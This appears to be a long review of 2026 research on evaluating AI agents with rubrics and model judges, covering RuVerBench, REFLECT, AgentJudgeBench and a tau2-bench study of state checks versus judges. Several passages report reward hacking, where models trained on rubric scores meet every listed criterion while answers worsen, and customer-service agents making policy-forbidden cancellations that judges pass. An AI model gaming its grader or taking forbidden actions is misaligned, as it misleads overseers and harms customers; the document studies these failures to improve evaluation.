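The same author may write different rubrics for the same task. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) had one model write three rubrics for each of 100 coding tasks, with the same instructions each time. The score of the same code change differed by 0.11 on average between rubrics. Rankings of four changes per task had a rank correlation (tau) of 0.73 to 0.75 between rubrics, compared with 0.96 when the judge graded the changes again with the same rubric.

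The researchers treat a rubric as a sample of everything the task requires. A score can therefore be wrong because the sample is unrepresentative or because the judge misjudges a criterion, and running the judge again does not reveal the first problem. Averaged over tasks, the three sets of rubrics were about equally good at giving higher scores to changes that passed the benchmark's tests than to changes that failed. Averaging over many tasks may partly cancel random differences between rubrics, but consistent differences between rubric authors may remain. The rankings in *RubricAtlas* still differed after averaging over 98 tasks.

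A shared rubric can hide disagreement between judges about which criteria matter. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) let each model judge write its own rubric before grading, and the average correlation between scores was only 0.22 to 0.25, depending on the model. When the judges reused identical rubrics, it was about 0.59. High agreement between judges who share a rubric is therefore weak evidence that they would have chosen the same criteria.

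### Do rubrics reward what is easy to list?

Even a disputed rubric makes disagreements easier to trace than an unexplained mark does. If two graders using a rubric give a report 0.45 and 0.65, they can find the criteria on which they differ and reread the relevant passages, which is much harder when graders have only written "six out of ten" and "eight out of ten". Breaking the question into specific criteria can also bring graders' judgements closer to those of experts. In *RubricsTree* (2026), replacing broad principles with a tree of yes/no criteria raised a grader's agreement with six clinical experts on the work of health agents from 0.291 to 0.876, where 1 is perfect.

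Rubrics can also distinguish between failures. SWE-bench gives the same verdict to every code change that fails its tests. Gerek and colleagues found that a judge, without running any tests, gave an average rubric score of 0.47 to changes that passed none of the tests for the reported problem and 0.72 to those that passed some.

These benefits depend on the quality of the rubric. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on a test of model judges from 55.6 per cent with no rubric to 42.9 per cent.

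A deeper objection to rubrics is that experts recognise some qualities more easily than they can list them. A criterion such as "names three competitors" is easy to write, but good judgement about what matters is hard to specify. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 was given different prompts to produce work at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers scored the work with rubrics written by legal experts, and also chose the better piece from pairs.

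The order produced by comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, against 0.150 for the order produced by rubric scores. Comparisons also took less than half the time. The gap was smaller for individual judgements, which matched the intended order 67 per cent of the time for comparisons and 54 per cent for rubrics, where guessing would give 50. The researchers had built the intended order in with their prompts, although a lawyer with over 30 years' experience considered the differences realistic. The prompts may have mostly changed qualities that the rubrics did not mention. That would put rubrics at a disadvantage in this test, but missing such qualities is also the weakness we would expect if the objection is right.

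The problem gets worse when developers train a model to maximise a rubric score. In medical consultations, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that this training raised the coverage of the model's answers by 5 points but lowered their appropriateness by 28. Two model judges comparing the answers without a rubric preferred the untrained model's, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that better judges reduced the problem but did not remove it, because a model can meet every listed criterion while becoming less precise or less concise. A rubric has the same gaps when it is used to evaluate an agent that was never trained on it, though that agent has less opportunity to exploit them.

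Longer reports also tend to score slightly higher on ResearchRubrics (a correlation of about 0.24 to 0.28 for Gemini's and OpenAI's agents). The rubrics may reward length, or longer reports may contain more of what a reader needs. Wang and colleagues tested their own rubrics by padding some reports and deleting material from others. Padding had no detectable effect, while deletions lowered the scores for the affected analyses, so at least these rubrics rewarded content.

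Rubric designers have several replies to the objection. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for research reports, has separate items for coverage and quality, so a report that only mentions a topic doesn't get credit for handling it well. *RubricAtlas* pools questions from many analysts, so a score is less likely to depend on what one person overlooks.

Builders can also test a rubric before using it. Gerek and colleagues scored the accepted solution to each of 500 coding tasks against the rubric for that task. The solutions averaged only 0.81, and 47 scored below 0.5. A low score may mean that the rubric demands something unnecessary, that the accepted solution has faults or that the judge made a mistake, so builders can use low scores to choose which tasks to inspect. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) uses models in the role of experts to rate how relevant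 each criterion is to the task. It mixes in generic criteria and criteria from neighbouring subjects to test whether these receive lower ratings.

These tests are better at finding criteria that do not belong in a rubric than criteria that are missing from it. Evaluators can look for missing criteria by comparing reports. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from a developer of research agents, found that comparing two reports gave more stable results than scoring them separately, but that each comparison was expensive because the reports were so long. A preference also does not show what was wrong with the losing report. A team could therefore use a rubric for most of its grading and have experts compare a small sample of reports without it. If the experts keep preferring reports with lower scores, the team can ask them why and may turn their reasons into new criteria.

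## How accurately model judges find faults

In two benchmarks from 2026 that test these tasks separately, model judges are far better at checking whether work meets a specific criterion than at lowering its overall score when it doesn't. For example, the heat-pump report omits the condition that homes completed the trial. An evaluator can ask the judge whether the report mentions that condition, or ask for a score for the whole report and see whether the omission lowers it.

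### Checking a named criterion

RuVerBench, which Peng and colleagues built from existing rubrics, tests whether a judge can check one criterion at a time. Each of its 2,458 items pairs a piece of an agent's work with a criterion, and the judge decides whether the work meets it. The work is a research report in 1,615 items and a coding agent's trace in the other 843. The reports average about 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and the traces about 49,000.

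Two groups of people, one hired and one internal, independently labelled every item. They agreed on 90.4 per cent of the items (kappa 0.808), and the researchers settled disagreements by going back to the evidence. In the final labels, the work met the criterion in 39 per cent of research items and 83 per cent of coding items. Because the coding labels are so uneven, the researchers report balanced accuracy, shown in the table in per cent.

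| Grader | Research reports | Coding traces |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Internal annotators | 93.6 | 86.2 |

The two human groups averaged 94.5 on research reports and 90.5 on coding traces, so the best model judge in each domain was about as accurate as they were on average. But the two groups differed widely on coding. The hired annotators were 5 points more accurate than GPT-5.4, while the internal group was slightly less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

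The comparison also favours the people, because the reference labels came from their own verdicts. Where the two groups agreed, their answer became the label, so a model judge that correctly noticed something both groups had missed would be marked wrong.

### What the high scores cover

Before labelling began, the researchers removed criteria that asked for a subjective preference, depended on missing information, combined several independent conditions or could not be decided from the evidence. The accuracy figures therefore do not show how well a judge would apply a criterion on which careful people may disagree, such as "explains the trade-off between cost and savings clearly".

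The judges of research reports also saw only the question, the report and the criterion. For the criterion "states that heating energy use fell by 31 per cent", a judge had to find that statement in the report but did not have to check whether the cited article supported it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 94.7 is therefore not evidence that it can check citations.

A judge with a balanced accuracy of 89.4 per cent can still raise many false alarms when most criteria are met. Suppose GPT-5.4 made both kinds of error at the same rate, 10.6 per cent, on the 843 coding items. It would flag about 130 of the 145 unmet criteria, but also about 74 of the 698 that the agent had met. More than a third of its "not met" verdicts would be wrong.

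### Where judges go wrong

Most judges checked the format of research reports more accurately than their logic or facts. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 95.1 on format and 86.4 on logic. On coding traces, the researchers identify tool use and project rules as the main weaknesses, because a judge has to follow both through the whole trace. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8 on judging whether an agent had kept track of its plan, but 72.1 on tool use. But tool use was Gemini 3.1 Pro's best coding category, and project rules were Claude Opus 4.7's.

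The researchers read the judges' explanations and found two common mistakes. The first is passing work that meets only part of a requirement. One criterion required a coding agent to combine similar tests into a single parameterized test. The agent did this for some tests and left others repetitive, but GPT-5.4 passed it. The second is adding a requirement that isn't in the criterion. Another criterion required a research report to describe GitHub's filters for code that matches public code. The report did so, but Claude Opus 4.7 failed it for not calling the filters a necessary safeguard.

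A judge may also replace the criterion with a rule that seems more sensible. DeepSeek V4 Pro had to check whether an agent had written to the user in Chinese. The agent had written in English, and the judge passed it because the user had written in English too.

Judges with similar scores often make different mistakes. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1 per cent on research reports and 20.6 per cent on coding traces. A judge's strictness can also change with the material, so evaluators should not assume that it will make the same mistakes on different kinds of work. GPT-5.4 tended to invent requirements when it graded coding traces, but it accepted near-matches when it graded reports.

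### Several criteria in one call

A judge that checks criteria one at a time has to reread the work for each one. With 26 criteria, about the average in ResearchRubrics, and a trace of average length, it would process about 1.3 million tokens. Evaluators can avoid most of this processing by putting several criteria in one prompt, which Peng and colleagues tested with six models on a fifth of the benchmark.

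Putting two to four criteria in a call changed accuracy on research reports by between −6.5 and +2.3 points. Accuracy fell much more on coding traces, where every model did worse with four or five criteria in a call, and GLM-5.1 lost 35 points with five. The exact sizes of these losses are uncertain because they rest on a fifth of the coding items, or about 170, of which about 30 would be unmet. But the losses at four and five criteria are too consistent to dismiss as noise.

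The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy, and the effect differs between judges. An instruction to pass a requirement only if it was explicitly and completely fulfilled raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on coding traces by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

### Why more votes stop helping

An evaluator can also run the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. This helps only on items where the judge is right more often than not. If a judge has probability p of being right about an item on each run, and the runs are independent, the majority of three runs is right with probability:

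p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If a judge has an 80 per cent chance of reaching the correct verdict on an item, taking the majority of three independent votes raises that chance to about 90 per cent. If the chance is only 30 per cent, the same procedure lowers it to about 22 per cent. Voting therefore reduces random errors but makes systematic ones more consistent.

In the experiment, three votes improved accuracy on coding traces by 0.4 to 3.3 points and changed accuracy on research reports by less than 1 point. Most of the benefit came within three to five votes. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was 3.6 points less accurate on coding traces with nine votes than with one. It was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the items, and on these items the extra votes produced a majority for the wrong answer.

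These were repeated votes from one judge. Different judges' errors overlap little, so a panel of three different models might correct more of them, but it would still make any mistake that most of its members share.

### Finding a fault that nobody has named

*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested the second task, in which the judge scores the work without being told what might be wrong with it. For each test, a language model inserted one fault into a real trace or report from a research agent and left everything else unchanged. This gave 472 pairs of original and faulty versions: 140 with a fault in the agent's reasoning, 132 in its use of tools and 200 in the final report.

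Some faults were serious. One edit inserted an invented finding by the US Congressional Budget Office into an agent's notes on tax rates. In another, the agent repeated an earlier search when it should have looked for a second experiment. Others were small, such as swapping two citation numbers or changing "admits" to "admit". Two annotators checked that the faulty version contained the intended fault and that the original did not, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.86.

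The judge scored each version separately and succeeded only if it gave the original the higher score. The table gives the percentage of successes when judges applied a general rubric to the whole trace or report.

| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7 | 27.3 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 26.4 | 54.5 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 50.8 | 38.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3 | 53.0 | 35.0 |
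| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 28.0 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 1.5 | 39.5 |

No judge did best on all three kinds of fault. GPT-5.3-codex, a model for coding agents, led on tool use and report quality but was well behind GPT-OSS-120B on reasoning. Its lead over GPT-OSS-120B on report quality was only two pairs out of 200.

Judges had particular trouble with claims that the agent's sources did not support. In the tool-use group, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 10 of the 11 pairs where the agent had chosen the wrong tool, but on only 37 per cent of the pairs with an unsupported or misattributed claim. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest on those pairs, at 51.9 per cent.

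### What a tie means

These figures are not comparable with the 50 per cent success rate of a coin toss between two versions, because a tie counts as a miss. A judge that gave both versions the same score every time would have a success rate of zero, and Qwen3-32B probably came close to doing this on reasoning.

For traces, the judge gave whole-number scores from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the researchers averaged them. A judge that picked all four numbers at random would succeed in about 45 per cent of pairs rather than 50, because about 10 per cent would be ties, which count as misses. The best result on reasoning was almost exactly the same, but this does not show that the judge was guessing. A careful judge should usually give similar scores to two long traces that differ in one step, so many of the best judge's misses could be ties.

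The best way to reduce misses depends on how many were ties, which the paper does not report. For example, two judges could each succeed in 45 of 100 pairs. One gives equal scores in 50 pairs and scores the faulty version higher in 5. It is usually right when its scores differ, so a finer scale might help. The other gives equal scores in 10 pairs and scores the faulty version higher in 45. It is right only half the time when its scores differ, so it cannot tell the versions apart.

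A tie may also be reasonable, since a report with one grammatical error probably deserves the same mark out of five as the corrected report. The success rate measures how sensitive a judge's score is to a fault, so this tie lowers it as much as a failure to notice an invented statistic.

Scores can also lose information by bunching at the top of a scale. In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that a model judge gave two versions of a research agent 99.95 and 99.99 out of 100 for depth on the benchmark DeepResearchGym. On another benchmark, a judge compared the two versions' outlines after five rounds of revision and preferred those from one version in 76 per cent of cases. This shows that a judge can strongly prefer one of two agents with nearly identical scores, though it does not prove that the preferred outlines were better.

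### Judging one step at a time

Judges detected more faults when they scored only the step or passage that the researchers had edited. For a trace, the judge's input also included everything the agent had done before that step. The table shows success rates for judges that had a rubric, and its trace columns cover only reasoning faults.

| Judge | Whole trace | Edited step | Whole report | Edited passage |
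|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7 | 20.0 | 14.5 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 21.4 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 55.7 | 38.0 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 55.4 | 32.5 | 56.9 |

Across runs with and without a rubric, the gains ranged from 2.8 to 34.3 points. One likely reason is that a fault in one step barely changes the overall quality of a long trace but can greatly lower the quality of that step. Some faults were easier to notice in the full work, however. For example, a passage that drifts off topic may look fine until the judge compares it with the rest of the report.

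The experiment makes step-by-step judging look easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers knew which step to show the judge. An evaluator would have to score every step of every trace. A judge that gives low scores to many sound steps could do well in this test but raise so many false alarms in practice that the real fault would be hard to find. Even when shown the faulty step, these four judges succeeded in at most 57 per cent of pairs.

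A general rubric improved the scoring of reports for every model tested, and raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on single passages from 23.2 to 56.9 per cent. The results for reasoning steps were mixed. Qwen3-32B succeeded in 34.3 per cent of pairs when it gave one overall score and 21.4 per cent when it scored several qualities separately.

### Choosing the best of several

Developers sometimes have an agent attempt a task several times and use a judge to pick the best attempt. *Time to REFLECT* imitated this by grouping each original with four to seven faulty versions. The judge succeeded only if it scored the original higher than every faulty version. Success rates were lower than when the original was paired with only one faulty version, and they fell most sharply for traces.

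Some of the fall follows from arithmetic. If a judge had a 90 per cent chance of scoring the original above each faulty version, and these chances were independent, it would score the original above all four in only 66 per cent of groups. Real results are not independent, because every comparison in a group uses the same score for the original. If that score is unusually low, it can fall below the scores of several faulty versions at once.

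The test only approximates what developers do. Its candidates were copies of one attempt with different faults, while real attempts may differ in their sources, conclusions and length. Those differences would often be larger and easier to see, but the judge would also have to compare the severity of unrelated faults.

### Why the two benchmarks give such different figures

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7 on RuVerBench's research reports but detected only 32.5 per cent of the faults that REFLECT planted in reports. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 show similar gaps, so the gap comes mainly from the tests, not the choice of judge.

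RuVerBench gives the judge a specific criterion to check, whereas REFLECT gives it only broad qualities such as coherence and factual accuracy, so it has to find the fault itself. A judge that detects a missing condition can answer "not met" on RuVerBench, but on REFLECT it might detect the same omission and still give both versions four out of five. The two percentages are also on different scales, since always giving the same answer earns 50 on RuVerBench and 0 on REFLECT.

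The faults in REFLECT may be harder to find. A judge can tell from the report alone whether it contains a required table, but it may need specialist knowledge to notice that an editor has changed "selenate" to "selenite", and it needs the sources to be sure that two citation numbers are in the wrong order.

Model judges can miss a fault even when told to look for it. When Chen and colleagues asked judges specifically about overreaching claims, the judges missed most of the edits that mattered, though the cut-off for a fail explains part of that result.

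Researchers could separate these causes by retesting judges on the REFLECT pairs with a yes/no criterion for each fault, such as "every citation supports the claim it follows". If accuracy rose to RuVerBench's level, the main problem would be the vague question and the coarse scale. If it stayed low, the judges would be missing faults even when told what to look for. For now, the heat-pump evaluator has good reason to write a criterion about the omitted condition rather than rely on a general quality score to reveal it.

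### Harder tasks

*AgentJudgeBench*, from August 2026, tests judges on 3,808 cases in which an agent has to call several tools and some calls need the results of earlier ones. For example, an agent might have to look up a customer's reservation before searching for a replacement flight. Six judges graded the work of five models, both with and without access to the correct answer.

The judges' agreement with the reference fell as the tasks got harder, and it fell 1.5 times as fast when they could not see the correct answer. On the hardest tasks without that answer, all six judges agreed with the reference 77 to 82 per cent of the time, though they ranged from a 20-billion-parameter model to frontier models. The paper calls this a structural ceiling. The similar scores are good evidence that size made little difference here, but they don't rule out a later model doing better. Errors in the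 reference could also produce a ceiling, for example if it accepts only one of several valid solutions.

Showing a judge the correct answer sometimes made it less accurate. Agreement fell by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and by 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper links these drops to judges relying too heavily on the supplied answer. A judge that does this can fail work merely because it differs from that answer. Asking judges to reason before answering and changing their temperature had almost no effect. Structured rubrics improved agreement by up to 6.5 points, but the gain varied with the combination of judge and agent.

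### Grading on a scale

Many rubrics ask for a mark on a scale, and a useful measure of a judge's accuracy on these is how far its marks are from an expert's. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, measured this for five models on four tasks. It divided the average difference from the experts' marks by the size of the scale, so an error of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 6 means the judge was off by 0.6 marks on average.

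The table shows the errors when the model received the entire rubric in one prompt.

| Task | Lowest error | Highest error |
|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.119 (GPT-4o) | 0.136 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
| Whether a model carried out a harmful request | 0.098 (GPT-4.1) | 0.146 (GPT-4o mini) |
| Answers to specialist biology questions | 0.120 (GPT-4.1) | 0.263 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
| Agents ordering DNA through a supplier's software | 0.038 (GPT-4.1) | 0.105 (GPT-4o mini) |

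The report's headline figure of 9 to 25 percentage points is the reduction in error compared with weaker model judges, not the judges' error itself. On the harmful-request task, for example, GPT-4.1's error was about 25 points lower than that of Prometheus, an older model trained specifically for grading.

GPT-4.1 also did at least as well as people without specialist training. Its error was 3 points lower than theirs on essays. On biology answers, its error was 1.5 points lower in the most cautious analysis, but that difference was not statistically significant. These comparisons used only three people per task, and the models are now old, so they are weak evidence about how current judges compare with human graders.

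A small error can also make a judge look more accurate than it is if most of the work deserves similar marks. After the researchers used a program to optimise the prompts for the DNA task, four of the five models had exactly the same error, 0.188, and the same statistics in every other comparison. These four had probably all given the same marks, perhaps one mark to every run. If every run did get the same mark, a grader could get within about 1.1 marks out of six on average without reading anything, and it is better to compare an error of 0.038 with 0.188 than with zero.

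Dev and colleagues recommend putting the whole rubric in one prompt, which seems to conflict with RuVerBench's finding that judges do better with one criterion at a time. Their results suggest the best method depends on the judge. Checking the items in each biology answer separately reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155 but raised GPT-4.1's from 0.120 to 0.144. The biology answers were also much shorter than a 49,000-token coding trace, so a strong model could probably keep track of all the criteria at once.

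The researchers also tried splitting up a rubric by rewriting it. A language model divided broad instructions into smaller criteria, and a program chose the weights using artificial examples. This gave larger errors than the original rubric for every model on both tasks where they tried it. The result is not evidence against asking about an expert's criteria one by one, because that method doesn't have a model write new criteria.

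### Order, length and self-preference

Peng and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found model judges were sensitive to the order of the answers and the wording of the prompt. Dev and colleagues also describe a bias towards longer answers and towards a model's own work. Some of these problems remain in newer models. In the 2026 experiment by Norman and colleagues, answer order strongly influenced even the most repeatable of 16 judges.

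Order bias is the easiest of the three to find, because the evaluator can show each pair in both orders, as Norman and colleagues did. *Time to REFLECT* does the same when judges compare two versions directly. A judge that scores one piece of work at a time cannot favour the first of two answers, though the order of the criteria in its prompt could still affect its scores.

Length is harder to separate from quality. The padding test in *RubricAtlas* suggests that judges with detailed criteria don't reward length for its own sake, but a judge that only has to pick the better of two reports can more easily do so.

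Self-preference means that a judge favours work by the same model, or a related one, more than the work deserves. A judge might pass 80 per cent of its own model's reports and 70 per cent of another model's, but this gap is not evidence of bias if independent graders find the same difference. The evaluator needs reference labels for both sets of reports to check whether the judge wrongly passes its own model's reports more often.

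RuVerBench offers indirect evidence on whether judges wrongly pass more work by related models. Gemini 3 Pro wrote some of the research reports, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate judge of them. Its balanced accuracy was 94.7, so it is unlikely to have given many undeserved passes. However, RuVerBench does not report separate false-pass rates for related and unrelated models. It does rank the judges separately on traces by each of four coding models, and these rankings were similar, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89.

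The two versions in each REFLECT pair have the same author and nearly the same length, so a judge's bias towards long reports or its own model's writing is unlikely to distort the measure of how well it finds faults. REFLECT therefore cannot detect these biases, and a judge with a perfect score could still have them when it compares different agents.

### Ways of validating a judge

Many researchers validate a judge by checking whether it prefers the same outputs as people do. *Time to REFLECT* argues that an overall preference shows little about which faults the judge noticed. For example, a person might prefer one of two heat-pump reports because its figures are right, while a judge might prefer it because its headings are clearer. They agree on this pair, but they could disagree on another pair in which the report with clearer headings has the wrong figures. Agreement with people's preferences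 is more useful if the evaluator only wants to know which agent people will like.

Another method is to show reviewers the judge's verdict and explanation and ask whether the verdict is reasonable. This is quick, but it measures whether reviewers can find a reason to object, and a fluent explanation may keep them from looking for one. It also favors the judge in borderline cases, where reviewers might accept either "met" or "not met" as reasonable.

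In Huang and colleagues' study, specialists working alone missed many of the planted errors, but they confirmed nearly all of the answers once the researchers revealed them. If the researchers had only asked for approval, they would not have learned how often the specialists missed errors on their own. A high approval rate for a model judge's verdicts has the same weakness, because reviewers may overlook the same faults the judge did.

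Independent labelling avoids this influence. Peng and colleagues did not let either group of annotators see the judges' verdicts or the other group's labels. The method uses mistakes that agents really made and measures both false passes and false fails, but it is slow. Labelling RuVerBench took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per item. Any mistake that both groups made also became part of the reference labels.

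Planting faults lets researchers test a judge on problems that people often miss, because annotators only need to confirm that the edit worked. But planted faults may differ from natural ones. REFLECT's editor made small, fluent changes to otherwise unchanged work, while a real agent that misreads a source may carry the mistake through several paragraphs. Comparing the scores of the original and faulty versions also doesn't measure false fails, because a judge that gives every original two out of five still succeeds if it gives each faulty version one.

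When a program can determine the correct result, it can supply the reference labels, but the choice of reference can change which judge looks best. In *AgentJudgeBench*, QwQ-32B agreed most closely with the program when judges could see the correct answer, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed most closely with human graders in a separate study.

An evaluator can combine these methods. For the heat-pump agent, people could label a random sample of reports without seeing the judge's verdicts, to measure how often the judge rejects sound reports and how well it catches common faults. If only 5 per cent of reports drop an important condition, a sample of 200 would contain about ten such reports, too few to measure the judge's accuracy on them. The evaluator could also delete the condition from 100 sound reports, run the judge on each one, and compare the results with those for the ten natural cases to see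 whether the planted omissions were unusually easy to find.

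## Code checks and model judges on the same agent runs

A company whose agent serves real customers does not have the stored final states that benchmarks such as tau2-bench use for grading, so it often has a model judge read each conversation instead. This works only if the judge would usually agree with a state check. Im tested whether the two agree by grading the same runs both ways.

### Four graders on 2,160 runs

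Im built agents on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini and gave each of them 90 tau2-bench tasks, 50 from the airline domain and 40 from retail. Each agent attempted every task 12 times, three times without safeguards and nine times with one of three sets of safeguards. Four graders then scored all 2,160 runs:

- The state check compares the final database and the agent's actions with the stored answer.
- The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and the tool calls, but not the company's policy.
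- The policy judge is the same model with the same prompt, plus the full policy.
- The write rule is a short program that compares two facts: whether the task called for a write, meaning a change to the database, and whether the agent made one.

The write rule has four possible results:

| | Agent made a write | Agent made no write |
|---|---|---|
| Task calls for a write | Correct action (pass) | Missed action (fail) |
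| Task calls for no write | Premature commitment (fail) | Correct refusal (pass) |

The state check failed the airline run with the forbidden cancellation, but the judge passed it. The judge's input includes tool calls, so the cancellation was probably there, but nothing in the conversation looked wrong. The write rule returned "premature commitment", so a developer can see what kind of mistake the agent made, whereas the state check shows only that the result was wrong. The policy judge was given the text that forbade such cancellations, yet it passed every forbidden write that human annotators later confirmed.

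Im called the judge twice on each run, and the two verdicts matched 98.2 per cent of the time, but the judge and the state check agreed on only 56.2 per cent of runs. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the state check failed, and failed only 17 of the runs that the state check passed.

### Which grader agreed with people

These figures don't show which grader is right when the two disagree, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the runs without seeing the stored answers or any grader's verdict. For each run, they judged whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. They discussed their disagreements and agreed on a final label for each point.

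Im chose the 120 runs to cover different patterns of disagreement, then weighted them to estimate results for all 2,160. The table gives each grader's estimated percentage agreement with the human labels. The last row is for a rule that always answers "yes".

| Grader | Request handled correctly | Policy followed | Right decision about the write |
|---|---|---|---|
| State check | 81.8 | 65.3 | 75.8 |
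| Write rule | 76.6 | 59.5 | 70.8 |
| Policy judge | 62.2 | 67.1 | 60.0 |
| Judge | 58.4 | 67.2 | 57.5 |
| Always "yes" | 56.8 | 68.8 | 55.6 |

On the first and third questions, the judge was barely more accurate than a rule that approves everything. The state check was much closer to the human labels, but it disagreed with them on almost a fifth of runs about whether the agent had handled the request correctly.

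### How many faulty runs the judge passed

On whether the agent handled the request correctly, Im gives the judge's false passes as 39.9 per cent and its false fails as 1.8 per cent. Both figures must be shares of all runs, because they add up to 41.7 per cent, which, apart from rounding, is the share of all runs on which the judge and the people disagreed. The first figure therefore does not mean that the judge caught 60 per cent of the faulty runs.

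Answering "yes" every time was right for 56.8 per cent of runs, so people failed the other 43.2 per cent. The runs that people failed but the judge passed made up 39.9 per cent of all runs, so the judge passed about 92 per cent of the faulty runs (39.9 / 43.2).

By the same calculation, the state check passed 7.0 / 43.2, or about 16 per cent, of faulty runs. It wrongly failed 11.2 per cent of all runs, or about 20 per cent of the sound ones. A company that replaced the state check with this judge would wrongly reject fewer sound runs but miss nearly all the faulty ones.

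### A stronger judge, with and without the policy

The judge's input might have been the problem. To save space, Im's program had kept only the first 600 characters of each tool result and removed the middle of long conversations. Im gave the judges the full text of the 120 labelled runs and also tried two larger models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows the judges' results on the 11 runs with a confirmed forbidden write and the 55 runs that people had judged correct on all three questions.

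| Grader | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Write rule | 0 | 2 |
| State check | 0 | 9 |

Neither the full text nor GPT-4.1 made much difference. GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly better at judging whether the agent had handled the request correctly (73.7 per cent agreement with people), but it still passed about half of the forbidden writes. When it also had the policy, it caught all 11, but it did so by failing almost every run, and a grader that failed every run would have caught them too.

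Im does not establish why the policy made GPT-5.6 Sol so strict. The model may have failed runs for real but minor breaches, of the kind that Sharma, Barke and Zorn found in many runs with a perfect tau2-bench score. If so, it was applying the policy to every step, while Im's annotators looked at whether the conversation ended in a state that the policy allowed. Reading the model's explanations for the 40 failed runs would show whether this was the reason.

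The result for forbidden writes also rests on only 11 runs. Even if those runs were independent, passing 6 of them would be consistent with a true pass rate from 23 to 83 per cent. The finding for the smaller models is firmer, because they passed nearly every forbidden write in every version of the test.

### What the write rule knew in advance

The write rule caught all 11 forbidden writes without calling a model, but it could hardly have missed them, because it fails every run with an unexpected write. Im counted a run among the 11 if the agent had made an unexpected write and people judged the decision about the write to be wrong.

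A fairer test of the rule uses all 53 runs in which people judged the decision about the write to be wrong. The rule caught 24 of them: the 11 forbidden writes and 13 runs in which the agent failed to make a necessary change. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent was right to make a change but made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. For example, the rule passes a run in which a customer asks to cancel one reservation and the agent cancels another, because the task called for a write and a write occurred. GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34 of the 53, and the state check caught 40.

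The rule also uses part of the answer key. Someone had already read the policy and worked out whether each task called for a write, while the judges had to work this out themselves. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a short program is better at interpreting policies than a language model.

Im suggests that companies could supply the missing information by deciding in advance whether each type of request should lead to a database write. This would work for questions about baggage allowances, which should never change the database, but not for cancellations, because the policy allows some and forbids others. To apply the rule to the airline run, the company would need a program that looks up the booking and decides whether the policy allows the customer to cancel it. That program would already do most of what a policy check does.

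The study is also limited because Im was one of the two annotators and the other worked for the same company. In addition, all the judges came from OpenAI, and the tasks covered only two kinds of customer service. But when Im kept only the labels that both annotators had agreed on independently, the write rule and the state check still beat the main judge at determining whether the agent handled the request and whether it was correct about the write.

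### Policy compliance

None of the four main graders did better than answering "compliant" every time when judging whether the agent followed the policy. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the policy, agreed with people on only 46 per cent of runs. This does not prove that all the graders were wrong, because the two annotators also found the question hard, and the final kappa between them was only 0.306. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.595 for the same labels.

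With labels this uncertain, a grader's low score may come from its own mistakes or from the labels. Im found that the ranking of graders on this question changed when the disputed labels were left out, so Im doesn't claim that any one grader is best. Im proposes turning each clause of the policy into a separate check on the trace and marking the clauses that need interpretation, so that people can at least see which clause they disagree about.

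### When rules reject good work

On tau2-bench, the state check was a better guide than the judges, but in *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), a study of agents that use websites, the official rules had a serious weakness that the judges largely avoided. The study collected 1,302 runs from five benchmarks. Six researchers specialising in web agents reviewed the runs and decided whether each agent had succeeded. The study then compared their verdicts with those of 12 model judges and the benchmarks' official scoring rules.

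One task asks for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. An agent replied that the closest national park to Portland is Acadia National Park. The rule failed the reply because it required the answer to be exactly "Acadia National Park".

The table compares the rules with the most precise judge. Precision is the share of runs passed by the grader that the experts also passed, and recall is the share of runs passed by the experts that the grader also passed.

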